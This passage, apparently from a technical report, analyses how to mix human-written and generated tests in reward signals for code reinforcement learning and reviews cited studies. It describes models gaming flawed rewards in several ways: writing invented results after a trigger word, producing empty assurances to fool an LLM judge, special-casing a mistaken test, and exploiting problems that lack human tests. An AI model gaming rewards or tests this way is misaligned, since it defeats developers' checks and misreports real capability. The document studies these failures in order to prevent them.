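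The developer should choose between these options by examining the false passes. If many share one fault, such as ignoring the order of the inputs, it makes sense to pause training when the gap widens, fix the tests and resume from an earlier checkpoint. If they are a mixture of near misses and the human-test score is still rising, the developer can continue until that score peaks, since stopping earlier would give up real progress.

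## What share of the reward should come from human-written tests

Human-written tests can correct mistakes in a generated-test reward, but developers rarely have enough of them to grade every problem. The mixing ratio is the share of the reward that comes from human-written tests. A ratio of 10% can mean three different things:

- Problem share: human-written tests grade 10% of the problems, and generated tests grade the rest.
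- Test share: every problem has one suite, and 10% of the tests in it are human-written.
- Score weight: every problem has two suites, and the reward is λ × (human-test score) + (1 − λ) × (generated-test score), with λ = 0.1.

### Three meanings of 10%

The differences are large when a suite gives a score of 1 only to programs that pass all its tests. In the median example, the generated tests use only sorted inputs, and the human-written test is median(3,1,2)=2. The table covers two groups of four programs and shows the advantage that GRPO gives the program that returns its second argument. In one group, the other three are the correct program and two that fail every test. In the other group, they all fail every test. The problem-share figures are averages over ten similar problems, one of which is graded by the human-written test.

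| Meaning of "10% human" | Problems that need human-written tests | Advantage with a correct program in the group | Advantage without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human-written tests | None | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Problem share | 1 in 10 | +0.84 | +1.56 |
| Test share | All | −0.58 | 0 |
| Score weight | All | +0.89 | +1.73 |

If human-written tests make up a share of the suite and a program must pass every test to earn the reward, the exact ratio hardly matters. One human-written test that exposes the fault cuts the reward to 0, whether the suite has nine generated tests or 99. But one mistaken generated test still rejects a correct program, so adding human-written tests removes false passes but not false fails. The ratio does matter if the reward is the fraction of tests passed, as in Nunez and Najafirad's CoVer. The second-argument program, which fails only the human-written test, would then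 get a reward of 0.9 with nine generated tests and 0.99 with 99.

A score weight helps least on hard problems. When the group has no correct program, the second-argument program earns 1 − λ and the others earn 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the second-argument program gets an advantage of +1.73 however small its reward, even at λ = 0.9. When the group has a correct program, training makes the second-argument program less likely only if λ exceeds two-thirds.

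### When a shortcut pays

Scoring only a share of the problems with human-written tests requires the fewest such tests, and a simple calculation suggests how large that share, now called λ, should be. Suppose a shortcut always passes the generated tests and never passes the human-written ones. An honest attempt is correct with probability q, and a correct program passes either suite. The shortcut then earns an average reward of 1 − λ and honest code earns q, so the shortcut earns more whenever λ is less than 1 − q.

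To make honest code the better choice, the human share must exceed 80% at q = 0.2, 40% at q = 0.6, and 10% at q = 0.9. The required share is therefore highest on hard problems and falls as the policy improves.

Errors in either suite raise the share of the reward that must come from human-written tests. If the generated tests reject half of all correct programs, roughly as the GPT-5.6-sol agent's tests did on real software issues, the share needed at q = 0.6 rises from 40% to about 54%. If the shortcut passes the human-written tests with probability a, the share must exceed (1 − q) ÷ (1 − a), and no share is large enough once a reaches q. At q = 0.6, a shortcut that succeeded as often as Rajan's two attackers, on 22.4% or 57.8% of tasks, would require a share of about 52% or 95%.

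*Rate or Fate?* (Rad et al., 2026), which develops the J measure described earlier, gives a more general rule that training should help if errors are random and J is positive. If J is −0.1 for the generated tests and 0.9 for the human-written ones, the weighted average is positive when the human-written share is above 10%. This average treats all wrong programs alike, but training favours the ones that pass.

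The calculation changes if the policy can tell which problems have human-written tests. It can then write honest code for those and use the shortcut on the rest, earning λq + (1 − λ). This is more than q at any human share below 100%, so no mixture removes the incentive. This can happen without the policy planning it. If the human-tested problems come from programming contests and the others from a company's software, training will reinforce the shortcut on company software because it earns reward there.

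A developer can make the human-tested problems harder to distinguish from the rest by drawing them at random from the full pool and giving all the problem statements the same format. The developer can also generate tests for the human-tested problems and choose at random which suite grades each attempt.

### Occasional use of an accurate checker

In the closest experimental test of this calculation, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained models to solve arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their checker accepted correct answers, but also any response that contained a chosen word.

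When the word was "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it before real working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

The researchers then used the accurate checker on some of the training steps. Where accuracy had levelled off, using it on one step in ten mostly solved the problem. In the "python" case, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, but one in two prevented it.

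The models began with an accuracy of about 20%, so the incentive calculation would require a human share above 80%. A share of half was enough, probably because the calculation assumes a policy must choose between the shortcut and honest work. In most of these runs, the models used the chosen word along with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then accepted nearly every response, so it had almost no influence on the updates, and the models learned from the accurate steps.

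Some shortcuts can also appear in otherwise correct code, as when Claude Opus 4 wrote a correct function but added a special case for one mistaken test. The second-argument program, however, is wrong in general because it ignores two of its inputs.

In another experiment, the flawed checker accepted the word "python" only some of the time. When it accepted the word 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. When it did so 50% of the time, the models did not exploit the word at all, even though 50% was higher than their initial accuracy, possibly because their accuracy without the shortcut passed 50% before the shortcut could spread.

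The share of the reward that must come from human-written tests also depends on how often the model uses a shortcut at the start of training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so its run looked like one with an accurate checker and needed no reward from human-written tests.

### Why 1% was nearly enough in school mathematics

A much smaller share worked in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems, using the log probability that the model itself would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as with training on the true answers.

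With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four judges did not prevent the collapse.

Rentschler and Roberts then gave the judge the true answer on a fixed share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the longer training when that share was 10%, and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

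The logarithm may explain part of this. Suppose the judge gives a correct solution a 90% probability of "Yes" and a persuasive wrong solution 99%. The wrong solution's reward is then higher by ln 0.99 − ln 0.90, or about 0.095. If the judge sees the true answer and gives the wrong solution only 0.01%, its reward is lower than the correct solution's by ln 0.90 − ln 0.0001, or about 9.1. One such loss cancels about 96 gains, so showing the judge the answer on roughly 1% of problems would remove the incentive to write persuasive wrong solutions. The training method also did not divide by the standard deviation, so a large loss kept its full effect.

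A pass-or-fail reward for code has no such imbalance. The policy loses at most one point for failing a human-written test and gains one point for a false pass on a generated suite.

Other features of the experiment also favoured a small share. The policy's input did not show which problems came with a true answer, and the same persuasive phrases worked on all of them, so a penalty on one problem discouraged their use on the others. The judge and the policy were the same model, so training could change both. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers also kept the judge's standard of correctness stable.

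Grading some problems with human-written tests does not improve a fixed suite of generated tests for the others. The generated tests may also miss different cases on different problems, such as unsorted inputs on one and very large inputs on another. Even human-written tests can miss a bug, whereas a school mathematics answer can be checked against a single correct number.

The same paper also includes a test of mixing rewards by score weight, using questions about written passages. The mixture combined a reward for matching the known answer with a judge's score for whether the passage supported the answer, after both were scaled to the same spread. Average accuracy on new questions was 57.0% with the mixture and 62.1% with the matching reward alone. On a separate test of whether a model follows a passage that contradicts common knowledge, the mixture scored 70.4% and the matching reward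 61.8%. The two rewards measured different qualities, so the result provides little evidence about how to weight two measures of correctness.

### Choosing which problems to label

Other experiments in mathematics suggest that the choice of problems matters as much as their number. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) rewarded agreement with the model's most common answer and obtained true answers for 20% of the problems. Training still collapsed when they chose those problems at random, but it stayed stable when they chose problems on which the true answer would change the advantages most.

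The researchers measure the distance between two lists of advantages, one calculated with the true answer and one without. In the median example, the generated tests give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the human-written test gives 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The distance is about 1.84. It would be zero if both suites accepted the same programs. A developer can't calculate the distance before obtaining the true answer, so the researchers trained small classifiers to predict it from features such as response length and how far the responses agreed.

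The problems without true answers also need to be selected. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that adding 3,000 unlabelled problems to 1,000 labelled ones without selection raised accuracy by 0.6 points. Using only the unlabelled problems on which the model's progress resembled its progress on the labelled ones raised it by 3.2 points. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, their method outperformed training on 45,000 labelled problems. On reasoning tasks, *GeoMin* (2026) also reports outperforming fully labelled training while using only 10% of the labels.

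Zhang found a way to identify the coding tasks that most need better tests. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted the false passes, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. Tasks with more false passes in this sample also had more during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, report that repairing the 18 worst suites in Zhang's experiment removes about half of the rewarded false passes.

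Zhang already had stronger tests for every task. A developer without them could have people read a few passing programs per problem, then write tests for the problems with the most false passes.

### Ten labelled problems in ZeroCoder

A developer can also use trusted tests to adjust the rule that turns generated tests into a reward. Fan and colleagues did this in ZeroCoder with ten labelled problems, each with a reference solution and tests, out of about 1,000 to 1,400 training problems. As described earlier, a selector picks the programs most likely to be correct from the pattern of passes, and a fixed selector can become less accurate during training. Before each training step, they retuned one of the selectors:

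1. The model writes programs and tests for the ten problems.
2. A computer runs every program against every generated test.
3. The selector chooses a program for each problem under 80 combinations of two settings. One setting reflects how rarely wrong programs pass wrong tests, and the other how strongly to favour large groups of programs and tests that agree.
4. The combination whose chosen programs most often pass the reference tests becomes the selector's setting for that step.

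The search took about 11 seconds of a 574-second step. Ten labelled problems can measure success only in steps of ten percentage points, which is too coarse to separate settings of similar quality. But Fan and colleagues found similar performance when they used 50 or 100 problems, so rough tuning seems to have been enough.

Fan and colleagues also gave the fixed selectors the same ten problems. On those problems, every method in this comparison used the reference tests to reward programs, but only the retuned selector also used the tests to choose its settings. As before, the table averages six pass rates, from LiveCodeBench, MBPP, Codeforces and the three difficulty levels of APPS. It gives a range for the four fixed selectors.

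| Model | Before training | Fixed selectors, no labels | Fixed selectors, ten labels | Retuned selector, ten labels | Reference tests for every problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.0 | 18.8–20.2 | 18.8–19.7 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 33.5–34.6 | 32.5–33.8 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 34.7 | 35.1–39.8 | 35.0–37.4 | 42.2 | 43.2 |

Adding ten labelled problems to the reward, a share of about 1%, did not visibly help the fixed selectors. Retuning the selector on the same ten problems beat the best fixed selector by 1.4 to 4.8 points. Two of the three APPS levels have only 60 problems each, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the retuned selector did better for all three models.

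The policy earned rewards from the ten problems' reference tests, so those problems were not held out. It may have improved faster on them than on other problems, and the settings that suited them could have become less suitable for the rest. Excluding them from the direct reward would reduce this risk, but they still could not serve as a held-out suite because their results would determine which programs earn rewards on every other problem.

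### What code experiments have compared

No published study of code reinforcement learning appears to have trained policies with several different shares of the reward, between 0% and 100%, coming from human-written tests and compared the results. One remedy Gupta and Joshi list for a faulty checker is occasional access to a trusted checker, and the only study they list for it is an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues.

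*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the nearest experiment in code, in which the researchers varied the amount of random error in the reward by deliberately reversing some test results. According to Gupta and Joshi, reversing the results for up to 15% of whole groups of programs kept the best score within two points of the score from error-free training, while reversing them for 10% of individual programs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, which they say does not represent persistent blind spots, such as those of a test suite with only sorted inputs.

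Several studies compare training on only generated tests with training on only human-written ones. In *Code-A1* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 56.75% accuracy when trained on generated tests and 56.23% when trained on human-written tests. In *Klear-CodeTest*, generated tests produced more sustained improvement than the original tests on medium and hard problems, with little difference on easy ones. If a developer's generated tests are this good, adding human-written tests to the reward may bring little benefit. These results don't show how a mixture would perform when the generated tests are weak.

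Increasing the share of human-written tests can also increase the effect of their faults on the reward. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks whose hidden tests reject some correct patches. Three training runs on a cleaned version of the data improved the model by an average of 4.0 percentage points across two benchmarks, while three runs on the original data improved it by an average of 1.4 points. Checking the existing human-written tests may therefore help more than raising their share.

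### Dividing 500 problems

Suppose a developer has 4,500 problems with only generated tests and 500 that also have human-written tests. Using the human-written tests for all 500 in the reward gives a human share of 10%, far below the 40% required by the incentive calculation at q = 0.6. The developer could raise the share by repeating the human-graded problems. But to reach 40% with 300 of them, each would have to appear ten times as often as each of the 4,500, and the policy might memorise the solutions.

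The table compares four ways to divide the 500 problems. The monitoring column shows how much the gap must rise from one check to the next to exceed sampling error, using the variability from the earlier 300-problem example. The last column shows the 95% margin of error for a policy that passes 60% of the final problems. Both columns assume one program per problem.

| Reward | Monitoring | Final evaluation | Human share of training problems | Detectable rise in the gap | Margin on the final score |
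|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50 | 50 | 8.2% | 15 points | ±13.6 points |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 6.3% | 11 points | ±9.6 points |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 2.2% | 8 points | ±6.8 points |
| 10 | 240 | 250 | 0.2% | 7 points | ±6.1 points |

The third split is a reasonable default. Moving 200 more problems into the reward would raise the human share by only about four percentage points and make both measurements about 40% less precise. The 100 reward problems are ten times as many as Fan and colleagues used to retune their selector, but too few to train a test writer as CURE and CoVer did, with trusted tests for about 4,500 problems.

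With 200 monitoring problems, the developer would notice a collapse but could miss a slow decline of three or four points. A comparison of two training methods can be more precise if both are evaluated on the same problems over several runs. Zhang found a difference of 0.20 points across five pairs of runs, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74.

The developer should draw the monitoring and final problems at random before choosing any for the reward. If the developer first chose the problems with the weakest generated tests for the reward, the problems left for monitoring would have stronger generated tests, and the measured gap would be too small.
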